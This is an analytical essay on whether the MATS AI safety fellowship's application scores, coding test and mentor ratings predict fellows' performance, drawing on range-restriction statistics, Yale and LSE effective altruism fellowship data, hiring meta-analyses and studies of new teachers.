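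A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of someone affects the scores for separate qualities. For instance, a mentor who is pleased with a fellow's project may also give that fellow a high score for knowledge of AI safety. MATS concludes that its mentors do this, and they probably do to some extent. But the scores would also be correlated if fellows who knew more about AI safety did better research. The analysis can't distinguish the two explanations.

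To do so, MATS would need different people to rate different qualities, or two mentors to rate the same fellow independently. Some fellows did have more than one evaluation, but MATS averaged these and did not report how closely they agreed, so the reliability of its mentor ratings is unknown. If the reliability were 0.5, even a perfect application process could not get an R² above 0.5, and an adjusted R² of 0.12 or 0.23 would look better against that limit.

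The halo effect also limits what a funder can learn from the ratings, because one overall impression can't show whether a fellow would be better at running experiments or at building an organization. The ratings don't isolate the top few fellows either, since 40% of the ninth cohort averaged 8 or more out of 10.

### Have the ratings gone up?

Ryan Kidd of MATS has said that its scores and ratings have predicted how fellows did. In the comments on his essay *AI safety undervalues founders*, a critic argued that the typical MATS participant had become worse over the last few cohorts. Kidd replied that measures of technical ability, including mentor ratings, job placements and the coding test, had "consistently increased", though he had no plots ready. Another commenter, who had taken part in the fourth and eighth cohorts, guessed that quality had declined slightly. They remembered more very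 impressive people in the fourth, but also more very incompetent ones.

The ratings in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* don't show a steady rise.

| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean rating | Share at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7th | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8th | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9th | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

Kidd was writing before the ninth cohort began, when the latest of the three available means was the lowest. He may have had earlier cohorts in mind, which the analysis doesn't cover. MATS calls the ratings "remarkably stable" and puts the share of high ratings at around 25–35%, a range that excludes both the 22% and the 40%. The increase in the ninth cohort is larger than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. The ninth cohort was also the first for which MATS added some central review to the streams' own selection, which may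 have helped.

But both the flat years and the rise are weak evidence of how good the fellows were. The mentors change from one cohort to the next, and if newer mentors care more about machine-learning skill than earlier ones did, the ratings could rise without the fellows getting better at what the critic had in mind. Mentors may also judge fellows against others in the same cohort, which would keep the average around 7 however good the fellows were.

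### After the program

MATS compares individual records with only one later outcome, publication. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for predicting which fellows would publish, in groups of 21 to 87 people. The intervals are very wide, running from 0.56 to 0.97 for the eighth cohort, which had 21 fellows.

All four intervals stay above 0.5, but this is weak evidence because a model almost never does worse than guessing on the people it was fitted to. By a rough calculation, a model with five to nine useless predictors would typically reach an AUC of about 0.7 or more in groups of these sizes. MATS expects lower figures on new data. The models also leave out another 154 fellows, whom MATS lists in second groups from the sixth to eighth cohorts. Three quarters of them had published.

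The most useful predictor in the eighth and ninth cohorts was the reviewers' score for publication record. It makes sense that people who have published before will publish again. This score is less helpful to a funder trying to spot talent early, because it favors people who have already shown their talent.

Judgments made during the program should predict better than earlier ones, because by then the fellow has done some research. Each fellow writes a research plan, which reviewers grade. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (SRP and FRP are two versions of the plan) compares these grades with mentor ratings and publications. The correlations with mentor ratings were +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06, the lowest being for the ninth cohort, when MATS had introduced a more ambitious grading scheme. Reviewers and mentors barely agreed, though they were judging the same people in the same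 few months. They may have been judging different qualities, since the newer scheme covers matters such as reducing AI risk, or one or both sets of scores may be mostly noise.

The grades had almost no correlation with whether a fellow published at all (+0.08, −0.03 and +0.04). The ninth cohort is weak evidence because its fellows had been out for only about six months, and just 12 of 87 had a publication. But most fellows in the two older cohorts had had more time to publish, and the grades didn't predict who published there either. MATS reports no other comparison between what it observed during the program and what fellows did afterwards.

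MATS considers mentor ratings a better measure than plan grades of whether a fellow did well, but it hasn't reported whether the ratings predict anything later. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists the eight analyses that cover several cohorts. Neither these nor the other 23 analyses compare a fellow's mentor rating with publications, jobs or any later achievement. The survey of alumni careers isn't linked to the ratings.

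For anyone who relies on a mentor's opinion when hiring or making grants, this comparison matters most, and MATS could make a first attempt now. It has mentor ratings for 370 fellows from the sixth to ninth cohorts and 584 entries in its publication tracker. It has already matched both sources to the research plans, so correlating ratings with publications would take little extra work. Publications are a poor measure of influence, as the careers of people like Kidd show, but a clear result in either direction would be more informative than anything now on the site.

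### Can MATS at least rule people out?

Based on these results, MATS hopes to identify people at the bottom who are unlikely to succeed, but considers fine ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork". If that is right, a program should use its scores to reject the weakest applicants and give little weight to the exact order of those near the top.

Some evidence supports the first part. In the policy review, streams ranked none of the 91 applicants who scored low on research skills. MATS also found that streams almost never ranked applicants its language model had recommended against for that stream, but that only about 3% of the model's favorable recommendations led to a ranking.

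The composite score's relationship to outcomes is less clear. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 applicants who reached the streams into ten groups by composite score.

| Group, by composite | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share ranked by a stream | 19% | 7% | 30% | 2% | 28% | 16% | 26% | 28% | 35% | 38% |

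MATS calls this a strong floor, says applicants in the bottom groups are "essentially never" ranked, and suggests a cutoff at the 30th or 40th percentile. But streams ranked 30% of the third group, a higher share than in the sixth, seventh or eighth. A cutoff at the 40th percentile would have removed a quarter of the people streams ranked (33 of 130).

Some of these low scorers probably reached the streams by other routes. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three, including one for high scorers on the coding test. Streams ranked five of the 14 people who came through the coding route, but none of the 14 regular entrants with the lowest composites. A low composite may therefore be a bad sign in someone with nothing else to recommend them, but it seems to matter much less once another selector has noticed the person. Among trainees from Neel Nanda's separate process,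 streams ranked five of the nine who had passed the composite stage and about the same proportion of those who had failed it.

The evidence that nobody can rank the top applicants is a little better, though it also concerns the streams' opinions. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared the composite's ranking with those of 25 streams that had each ranked at least five applicants. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to +0.88. MATS takes this to mean that some streams follow the composite closely and others look for something else. But most of the lists have ten names or fewer, and chance alone would produce about as wide a spread. The average correlation, weighted towards longer lists, is around 0.15, so the composite barely predicts which applicant a stream likes most among those it already likes.

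Mentors rate only the fellows MATS admits, and hardly any of them had low scores. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about whether low-scoring applicants would have done badly.

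## Why can a useful score look useless among those admitted?

A score that helps decide who gets in can lose most of its apparent value when researchers test it only on the people admitted. For example, *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) found no significant correlation between height and contribution to the team among 540 players from the 2018 NBA season, who ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches. Height obviously helps in basketball, but a very tall man may get into the league largely on his height, while a short one gets in only if he is exceptional at most other things.

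MATS checked its coding test in the same way, comparing scores with mentor ratings only among people admitted partly on those scores. Excluding low scorers weakens the correlation between scores and ratings. If the selection process also lets applicants make up for a weakness in one area with a strength in another, the correlation can weaken much further or even reverse.

### Losing the low scorers

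Suppose a program admits people strictly by one score. Put the score and later performance on scales where each has a standard deviation of 1 among applicants, and call the validity r. Then:

performance = r × score + everything else

"Everything else" is unrelated to the score and has a variance of 1 − r². Admitting only high scorers leaves this relationship as it was, but it narrows the spread of the scores. Let u be the standard deviation of scores among those admitted divided by the standard deviation among applicants. In the admitted group, the score now contributes r²u² to the variance of performance instead of r², while everything else still contributes 1 − r². A correlation is the slope (here r) times the spread of the predictor, divided by the spread of the outcome, so the correlation among those admitted is:

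r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the scores follow a bell curve and the program admits the top 10%, u is about 0.41. A validity of 0.40 then appears as 0.164 / 0.931, or about 0.18. Even admitting the top half would reduce it to 0.25. Psychologists call this range restriction.

Researchers mostly use the formula in reverse, to estimate the validity among applicants from the correlation among those admitted. RDocumentation's help page for the R function *rangeCorrection* gives this version. It recovers the 0.40 from 0.18 if the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it is the same at every score. It also assumes that the program chose people on this score alone, which Le and Schmidt (2006) note is rare.

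### Trading one strength off against another

Most programs look at several qualities and let a strong one make up for a weak one. Suppose coding and research judgment are unrelated among applicants, and each has a validity of 0.40. The program adds the two scores and admits the top 10%. An applicant who is weak in one skill must be strong in the other to get in, so the two skills have a correlation of about −0.71 among those admitted. A fellow with a low coding score tends to have excellent research judgment, which offsets most of the effect of weak coding.

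The calculation is similar to the one for a single score, but the formula is different. Admitting the top 10% removes 83% of the variance of the sum (1 − 0.41²). Performance depends on the two skills only through their sum, so the covariance between each skill and performance also falls by 83%, from 0.40 to 0.068. The variance of each skill falls only to 0.58, because people with the same sum can have different mixes of the two skills, and the variance of performance falls to 0.73. The correlation is therefore 0.068 / √(0.58 × 0.73), or about 0.10.

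If coding counts twice as much as research judgment, a fellow who scores one point lower on coding needs two extra points on judgment to reach the same total. The correlation between coding and performance among those admitted then falls to about zero.

| Who gets in | Coding and performance | Research judgment and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Top 10% on coding alone | 0.18 | 0.43 |
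| Top 10% on the equal sum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Top 10%, coding counted double | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Top 10% on the equal sum, if coding has no validity | −0.22 | 0.32 |

In the fourth row, coding and research judgment are equally good predictors among applicants, but someone who saw only the admitted fellows would conclude that coding was irrelevant and research judgment moderately useful.

Huber and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of ten million applicants to a degree program. Four qualities mattered equally for finishing the degree, and the program measured each of them imperfectly, one with a standardized test. When the program gave the test 30% too much weight and took the top 10% of applicants, test scores had little relationship to finishing among accepted students. The test was still useful, since about 60% of accepted students finished, compared with 55% when the program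 ignored it.

The last row of the table shows the reverse case, in which a useless test looks harmful. If a high score on a useless test can make up for real weaknesses, people admitted because of that score do worse than others who were admitted, so the score correlates negatively with performance in that group. Huber and colleagues conclude that finding no correlation among people selected partly by a test is evidence that the test works, because a useless test would show a negative one. This follows only if the selectors let high test scores offset weaknesses in things that predict performance, and if there is enough data to tell zero from a modest negative correlation.

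### The coding test again

MATS's data don't meet the second condition. Their pooled correlation is −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to +0.05. That interval includes both 0, which a useful but over-weighted test would produce, and, just barely, −0.22, which a useless test would produce.

MATS's selection was about as strict as the selection in the table. Of the 2,317 applicants with coding scores across the three cohorts, 249 (11%) passed its bar for admission. MATS calls the lack of correlation between coding scores and mentor ratings "a robust finding" because it appeared in all three cohorts. That makes a chance result less likely, but each cohort was selected in a similar way, which would distort each correlation similarly. MATS warns of "severe range restriction" in its comparison with an outside work test, and the warning applies here too.

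The coding test probably had less influence on admission than it does in the table, though. Coding scores predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.45 with the overall judgment that decided who got in. That correlation is 0.89 in the example where coding counts double. Selection is therefore unlikely to have reduced a validity of 0.40 to nothing.

If the overall judgment had a validity of 0.3 for mentor ratings, a useless coding test would have a correlation of about −0.13 with those ratings among fellows, and a test with a validity of 0.11 among applicants would have a correlation of zero. MATS's estimate of −0.09 lies between the two. If the overall judgment had a validity of 0.5, even a test with a validity of 0.19 among applicants would have a correlation of zero among fellows. These figures are only approximate because they treat dozens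 of separate decisions by research streams as one.

In the model, a predictor whose correlation among those admitted is zero or negative has been given too much weight, whether it is slightly useful or worthless. MATS was therefore probably right to reduce the test's role. It is less clear whether MATS should drop the test completely, although it would lose little if the test's validity is 0.11.

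### Yale's interviews

The same question came up among student groups in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. Yale's group had long advised other groups to be selective about who joined their introductory fellowships, but its organizers noticed that a couple of people who had barely got in had become extremely engaged. In *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive of Eventual Engagement*, Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside checked whether this was a pattern.

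Interviewers had scored each applicant from 1 to 5 on six qualities and added up the scores, and the group had admitted roughly the top 15 each time. McCurdy and Woodside ranked the fellows in each cohort by how involved they later became, from becoming president of the group down to dropping out of the fellowship and disappearing. They then calculated the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by interview score.

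| Cohort | Interviewed | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Fall 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

They argued that if the scores could not rank the people they had admitted, there was no evidence that the last person admitted was better than the first one rejected. They tentatively advised groups to stop being selective if they had enough room.

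One commenter asked whether range restriction could explain the result. Another used the basketball comparison and suggested measuring the engagement of everyone the group had interviewed. A third thought there was too little data to conclude that the relationship was weak, and asked for the intervals. McCurdy and Woodside agreed that range restriction was a concern, especially for summer 2020, but pointed out that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed for the spring cohorts.

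The formula for a single score suits Yale better than MATS, because the Yale group chose people almost entirely by their interview total. If the interviews had a validity of 0.40, the correlation among those admitted would be about 0.29 when 15 of 22 people were admitted and about 0.23 when 15 of 40 were, so range restriction would have hidden only part of the relationship. The small cohorts are a bigger problem. Combining all four gives a correlation of about −0.04, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.30, which just includes the correlation that a validity of 0.40 would have produced among those admitted.

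The argument about the last person admitted is correct, but it would also hold for a good score, because applicants ranked next to each other differ very little. It doesn't show that the fifteenth applicant was no better than the fortieth. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who more than half a century earlier called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people it selected.

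McCurdy and Woodside also argued, more practically, that interviews take a lot of time and leave room for bias, so a group should want some evidence that they work before continuing with them. Two years had produced none. This argument is persuasive for a student group that can take nearly everyone. But MATS has to turn away most of its applicants, so it needs to know which score is the least bad.

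### The reply from the London School of Economics

The effective altruism group at the London School of Economics (LSE) followed Yale's example after its first introductory fellowship, for which it had rejected about 60% of applicants. It scored written applications on altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness, commitment and prior understanding of effective altruism. It held online discussions among four to six applicants, with a facilitator taking notes, instead of individual interviews.

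The group used two outcomes. One was engagement with its activities, which it could measure only while the fellowship was running. The other was facilitators' ratings of the quality of each fellow's contributions to discussions.

As at Yale, the total application score did not predict engagement. Here, two strong relationships within the total canceled out. Fellows with better interview scores engaged more, and those with better written scores engaged less. In both cases, a difference of one standard deviation in the score went with a difference of about one standard deviation in engagement. Within the written score, altruism and prior understanding were associated with more engagement, and open-mindedness and commitment with less.

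Discussion quality was easier to predict. A one-standard-deviation increase in the total score went with an increase of 0.72 standard deviations in discussion quality, and almost all of this association came from the interview score. That makes sense, because the interview was a discussion. But facilitators scored both the interview and discussion quality, so a good first impression may have influenced the later rating.

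The LSE group's approach has one advantage, which is that a regression that includes everything the selectors used compares people who are alike on the other scores. The trade-off between strengths then no longer distorts the result, so selection is unlikely to explain the strange finding that committed applicants engaged less. More likely, the sample was too small, as the group itself thought, or the question about commitment measured something else.

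The separate scores predicted a combined measure of performance with an R² of 0.69, compared with 0.35 for the total score. The group took this as a reason to change the weights. But R² almost always rises when a model has more predictors, and with one small cohort, much of the improvement could be noise. Although the LSE results show that a total can hide useful components, a program would need to test the new weights on another cohort before relying on them.

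### What would settle it?

Statistical corrections can only partly fix this problem. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants to a school that admitted the top 10% on the sum of two measures. The correction formula for a single score underestimated the true validity by 0.14 on average, even after they adjusted for the trade-off. Three methods that also used the selection record gave estimates that averaged within 0.03 of it. But in a single simulation, with 100 people admitted (about as many as a MATS cohort), the error was typically about 0.1, and about one time in twenty the estimate was at least 0.23 too low or 0.12 too high.

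These methods also need a record of everything that influenced admission, but the streams at MATS relied partly on interviews and personal judgment. Personnel psychologists also disagree about how far to correct.

The best evidence comes from admitting people regardless of their scores. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) describes a Second World War study in which 1,036 men entered US Army pilot training whatever they had scored on the aptitude tests. Among the men who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war, some of the tests had no significant correlation with success in training, and one had a negative correlation. Among all 1,036 men, every test had a significant correlation with success, and the correlation that was negative in the smaller group was positive.

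The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) likewise describes a random sample of applicants as the ideal basis for estimating validity. A fellowship could fill some places at random from applicants who meet a minimum standard. This would be slow. With 20 such places per cohort, it would take five cohorts to reach 100 people, and even then the interval around a correlation would be about 0.2 either way. Some places would also go to people mentors would not have chosen.

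It would take far fewer resources to give every applicant the test and hide the results from everyone who makes decisions. In the two-skill example, when the program chooses people on coding alone, research judgment still correlates at 0.43 with performance, slightly above its true validity. The same would hold for coding if nobody used the coding score. Reviewers would still see signs of coding ability elsewhere in the application, so some distortion would remain, but probably far less.

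The other option is to follow up rejected applicants. They have no mentor ratings, but a program can look up their later jobs and publications. The main difficulty is that admission itself may help people, so fellows could do better than rejected applicants even if the scores were worthless. Near-miss comparisons are meant to separate the effect of admission from what the scores predict.

Following up on rejected applicants would have been nearly useless at Yale, because the organizers knew of only about three who had ever become involved, and all of them had reapplied and completed the fellowship. The LSE group did measure engagement among the applicants it rejected. Those it admitted were 35% more likely to engage, but the difference was no longer significant after the group accounted for application scores. A follow-up is more promising for MATS, because its rejected applicants can enter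 the field through other programs and employers.

MATS may already have some of the data it needs. The summer 2026 composite left out the coding test, so mentor ratings from that cohort should give a fairer check on the test than ratings from the previous three cohorts, although a few applicants still reached the streams because of their coding scores. The same cohort could also provide a small check on the composite. MATS counts eight trainees from Neel Nanda's process who failed the rubric stage but still received an offer or a place on the waiting list. Mentor ratings for those who took part would show how well some of the people the composite rejected did in the program.

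## How well do work samples and trial periods predict performance in a job?

Psychologists who study hiring have data on far more people than AI safety programs have trained, so their results give a better idea of the validity a fellowship could hope for. The work sample is the closest match to the tests and trial projects that fellowships use. A candidate does a selection of tasks like those of the real job, under standard conditions, and assessors score them using a system developed with experts in the occupation. Neel Nanda's 12-hour research task is nearly a work sample, although each applicant chooses a different problem, which makes the results harder to compare.

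### How 0.54 became 0.33

For two decades, the usual estimate of the correlation between work sample scores and job performance was 0.54. Hunter and Hunter published it in 1984, using supervisors' ratings to measure performance. Schmidt and Hunter repeated it in a 1998 review that has more than 6,500 citations, and no other predictor in the review did better. At a correlation of 0.54, the candidate with the higher score would be the better worker in 68 of every 100 pairs.

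*A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005) reviewed the older literature. Hunter and Hunter had not recorded which studies they used. Another review from 1984 had found an average uncorrected validity of 0.32, but from only seven studies.

An influential 1974 review by Asher and Sciarrino counted written tests of job knowledge as work samples, along with tests that ask people what they would do in a given situation. Some of its studies compared only the top and bottom thirds of a group. Leaving out the middle third exaggerates a correlation, so 0.30 would come out at about 0.36. In other studies, the person rating a worker's performance had also given the test or knew the score. Roth and colleagues averaged six correlations with this last problem and got 0.69.

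That figure is a reason for caution about any fellowship where the same people make both the early and the later judgments, as in the LSE group. A high correlation between the two may only mean that the mentors haven't changed their minds.

After excluding such studies, Roth and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between work-sample scores and supervisors' ratings. The ratings are unreliable, which lowers the correlation. Their reliability is a little over 0.6, and dividing 0.26 by the square root of that figure gives 0.33, which estimates how well the test predicts performance itself. A program that compares test scores with mentor ratings would probably find a correlation closer to 0.26. At 0.33, the candidate with the better score is the better worker in 61 of 100 pairs.

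### The revised table

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compare Schmidt and Hunter's estimates with their own 2022 estimates. They estimate that in about 90% of settings, the validity is higher than the figure in the last column below.

| Predictor | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Low end across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
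| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Questionnaire on past experience, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Assessment center | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same planned questions and scores the answers consistently. For interviews without this structure, the estimated correlation with job performance fell from 0.38 to 0.19. In an assessment center, trained assessors rate candidates, usually for management jobs, on several simulated exercises.

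The best predictors are mostly specific to a job. This favors tests built around the work AI safety researchers do, but such tests take time to design and vary in quality. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of validities run from 0.18 to 0.66. A fellowship that asks every applicant the same five questions in the same order has a simple structured interview, but it can't assume a validity of 0.42, the midpoint of that range.

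Some of the figures are also less certain than they look. *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (2025) points out that the evidence on these tests came mainly from a very brief 1993 meta-analysis. Sackett and colleagues have already raised their estimate for assessment centers from 0.29 to 0.33 without any new data on the centers. They raised it because another study had found that supervisors agree less when rating managers (a reliability of 0.46) than when rating other workers (0.61), and less reliable ratings lead to a larger correction.

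They also report a newer meta-analysis of cognitive tests, covering 113 studies from this century. Its estimate of 0.23 is well below the 0.31 in the table. The researchers who conducted it suggest that the estimate fell because manufacturing jobs dominated the older data, while modern jobs depend more on teamwork. That explanation is plausible, but it is a guess.

Programs with thousands of applicants may prefer to ask people how they would handle a situation instead of having them do the work. *The validity of single-response situational judgment tests* (2025), a meta-analysis of one quick version of this approach, found a validity of 0.18, or 0.20 after correction. Most of its studies took place in laboratories where participants had little at stake.

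### Did earlier researchers correct too much?

The estimate for work samples fell from Hunter and Hunter's 0.54 to Roth and colleagues' 0.33 because of better data. Both estimates correct for unreliable ratings but not for range restriction. The estimate for cognitive tests fell largely because Sackett and colleagues dropped the correction for range restriction, and psychologists are still arguing about whether they should have.

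The argument depends on the difference between predictive and concurrent studies. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later measure the performance of those who got the job. In a concurrent study, they test people who already have the job and compare the scores with performance at about the same time. Around 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent. But only predictive studies show how widely scores vary among applicants, so earlier researchers measured range restriction in those studies and applied the average to all the studies, including the concurrent ones.

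Sackett and colleagues argue that this greatly overcorrected the concurrent studies. If an employer hires the top half of its applicants by test score, the standard deviation of the scores among those hired is about 40% lower than among all applicants. If it hires the top half on some other judgment that has a correlation of 0.5 with the test, the standard deviation is only about 8% lower. Employees in a concurrent study almost never got their jobs through the test being studied. Sackett and colleagues therefore recommend making no correction unless there is a sound basis for estimating the restriction.

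Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that a lack of information about range restriction doesn't mean there was none. They cite evidence that restriction varies by test. The standard deviation of employees' scores is typically around 90% of applicants' for personality tests, but around 70% for cognitive tests. They would estimate the missing applicant data from national norms, reduced by about 10% because applicants for one job are more alike than applicants in general.

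Oh and colleagues also point to older meta-analyses in which predictive and concurrent studies found about the same validity. If predictive studies had much more range restriction, their correlations should have been lower. This suggests they didn't, but employees have less reason than applicants to try hard on a test, which could lower the correlations in concurrent studies by a similar amount.

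Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, adds that employers select for ability even when they don't test it, by looking at education and holding interviews. People also tend to move into jobs that suit their abilities. Both would make employees more alike in ability than applicants. He also notes that the evidence on cognitive tests covers 88,894 people, compared with 7,864 for structured interviews.

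The dispute has continued. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* argues that many concurrent studies report the standard deviations needed for a correction, and that researchers should correct the vast majority of them. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*, proposed different methods for ranking predictors. One of their main objections was to comparing a corrected estimate for one predictor with an uncorrected estimate for another. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, replied that most of the criticisms were unrelated to their rule about when to correct.

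Sackett and colleagues seem right that a correction measured in one kind of study may not suit another. Some practitioners told them they had never been able to reproduce the old, higher validities in their own organizations. But hiring usually narrows the range of scores at least a little, so the uncorrected estimates are probably somewhat low, especially for cognitive tests.

### What it means for a program

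If the standard deviation of cognitive scores really is 70% as large among employees as among applicants, correcting for selection on a single score raises the estimated validity of cognitive tests from 0.31 to about 0.42. The candidate with the better score would then be the better worker in 64 of 100 pairs instead of 60.

The disagreement matters more for choosing which tests to combine. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of a combination of six predictors with and without a cognitive test. Leaving out the cognitive test lowered the validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with their revised ones. If they are right, a fellowship with good interviews and work samples would gain little by adding a general ability test, but if their critics are right, a fellowship that leaves it out might be giving up a cheap and useful measure.

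The validity of 0.61 is encouraging because it implies picking the better performer in 71 of 100 pairs. But Sackett and colleagues calculated it from the averages of many separate studies, using the best weights for those averages. A fellowship that estimated its own weights from a few dozen people would do worse. Some of the gain from combining measures would also disappear if the measures overlapped, as several reviewers' impressions of the same application do.

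Kulikowski argues that cognitive tests predict performance better in more complex jobs, which presumably include research. But applicants to competitive fellowships are probably more alike in ability than applicants for most jobs, so a cognitive test would distinguish less well between them. Roth and colleagues found no clear relationship between a job's complexity and how well work samples predict performance in it.

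Both sides would accept some correction for MATS's coding test, because MATS knows how widely scores varied among its applicants.

### What a year of teaching reveals

The revised table has no entry for job tryouts, in which an employer watches someone do the job before deciding whether to keep them. Some of the best evidence on longer observation comes from schools, where economists can follow new teachers for years. They usually measure a teacher's "value added", which is how much their students improve on tests compared with similar students taught by other teachers.

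*Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information* (Staiger and Rockoff, 2010) reports that schools can tell very little at the time of hiring about how well someone will teach. In 1997, Los Angeles more than doubled its hiring of elementary school teachers, to 3,335, because the state was paying districts to reduce class sizes. The later results of these teachers were no worse than those of teachers hired just before. If the district had previously been picking the best applicants, the larger group should have been worse on average.

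In New York, teachers who scored one standard deviation higher in the interview for an alternative training route raised their students' math scores by 0.013 standard deviations more. A one-standard-deviation difference in lasting teaching ability raises scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, so the interview had a correlation of only about 0.09 with ability. Researchers predicted ability better by giving new math teachers a set of tests and questionnaires and combining the results into a cognitive score and a noncognitive score. By the same calculation, each score had a correlation of about 0.22 with ability.

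A year in the classroom is far more informative, though still noisy. In New York, a teacher's math results in one class correlate at 0.39 with the same teacher's math results in another. If ability stayed constant, one year of results would correlate with ability at about 0.62, the square root of 0.39, and two years at about 0.75.

New teachers' ability changes over time, however. *Do First Impressions Matter?* (Atteberry, Loeb and Wyckoff, 2015) studied elementary school teachers who started work in New York between 2000 and 2007. Its main analysis covers 966 math teachers with results for each of their first five years. The findings for math are below, with the share of variation explained converted into a correlation.

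| What the school knows | What it predicts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Background, such as credentials and college | Average results in years 3 to 5 | Below 0.18 |
| Results in year 1 | Results in year 3 | 0.28 |
| Results in years 1 and 2 | Results in year 3 | 0.42 |
| Results in years 1 and 2 | Average results in years 3 to 5 | 0.51 |

A second year of observation improved predictions a great deal, partly because second-year results were two to three times as informative as first-year results. Many teachers describe their first two years as a blur, and a first-year score may reflect how someone copes with a new job as much as how well they will teach. Predictions also improved when the outcome was a three-year average, because luck has a large effect on a single year's results.

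New teachers' first-year results predicted their later results much less well as time passed. The correlation was 0.36 with results one year later, but 0.13 after five years. In 100 pairs of new teachers, the one with the better first year would also do better a year later in 62 pairs, and after five years in 54. For teachers with at least six years of experience, the correlation fell only from 0.42 to 0.32. Luck affects both groups, so the faster decline among new teachers suggests that they improve at different rates from one another.

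AI safety trainees are more like the new teachers. Someone who starts slowly because they are new to machine learning may overtake a fellow who already knew the tools. A mentor who watches them for only ten weeks could easily mistake prior experience for talent.

Atteberry and colleagues found that predictions were most accurate at the extremes. Of the math teachers in the bottom 5% after two years, 75% were in the bottom third over the next three years, and 8% were in the top third. Of those in the top fifth, 69% stayed in the top two fifths, compared with the 40% expected by chance. This somewhat supports MATS's hope of identifying people who are unlikely to succeed, but the predictions required two years of results, and they predicted the same kind of measure they were based on.

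### Should trials be longer, or should there be more of them?

Some employers told MATS that three months is too short to judge a researcher, while others wanted four-week trials for more people. Staiger and Rockoff studied a similar choice by simulating a school district that learns about its teachers only by employing them. Students do worse whenever a novice replaces an experienced teacher. One year of results has a reliability of 0.40.

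In their model, the district gets the best average teaching by dismissing about 80% of new teachers after the first year. This loses many good teachers, but keeping a weak one is worse, because a weak teacher with tenure may stay for decades, while a replacement catches up within a few years. Even if the reliability were only 0.20, the best dismissal rate would be above 70%.

The value of longer observation depends on whether the district has to wait. The gains below are in standard deviations of student test scores.

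| When the district may dismiss a teacher | Average gain |
|---|---|
| After year 1 only | 0.080 |
| After year 1 or year 2 | 0.095 |
| After any of the first four years | 0.101 |
| After year 2 only | 0.075 |
| After year 4 only | 0.061 |

When the district can delay its decision, it still dismisses two thirds of new teachers after the first year, but takes longer to decide about those it is unsure of. Most of the benefit of waiting comes from the second year. Making everyone stay longer does harm, because the district keeps teachers it already expects to be weak.

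This suggests that fellowships should give many people short trials, then give longer ones to those who look promising and those who are still hard to judge. Nanda's process works roughly this way, while MATS mostly gives extensions to those who look promising.

But the model leaves out some important drawbacks. Rothstein (2013) points out that it lets a district replace any number of teachers without affecting the quality of applicants or the salaries they expect. If a program were known to drop most of its trainees, good candidates with other options might not apply. Trials also take up the time of mentors, who are scarce, even when trainees are easy to replace. A trainee whom a fellowship wrongly drops can still have a career in the field, but may become discouraged and leave.

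Better information before hiring could be worth as much as the trial. In the simulation, with ten applicants for each vacancy, a hiring test with a reliability of 0.20 doubled the total gain. Under Staiger and Rockoff's definition of reliability, such a test has a correlation of about 0.45 with lasting ability. That is higher than the average for any single predictor in the revised table, but a good combination of predictors might reach it.

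### From job performance to a research career

These results are less directly useful for AI safety than their precision suggests, because most of the evidence on work samples doesn't test prediction over time. Roth and colleagues found only one usable correlation from a study of applicants. The rest came from people who already had the job, so the estimate of 0.33 mainly shows that people who do well on a sample of their work also tend to do their work well, and it is harder to forecast how a beginner will perform in two years.

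Work samples also suit beginners less well. Sackett and colleagues note that they generally don't work for entry-level jobs in which people learn the skills after they are hired. If a physicist and a machine-learning engineer each trained a neural network as a test, the results would mostly show who had done it before, and would poorly predict how the two will compare in five years.

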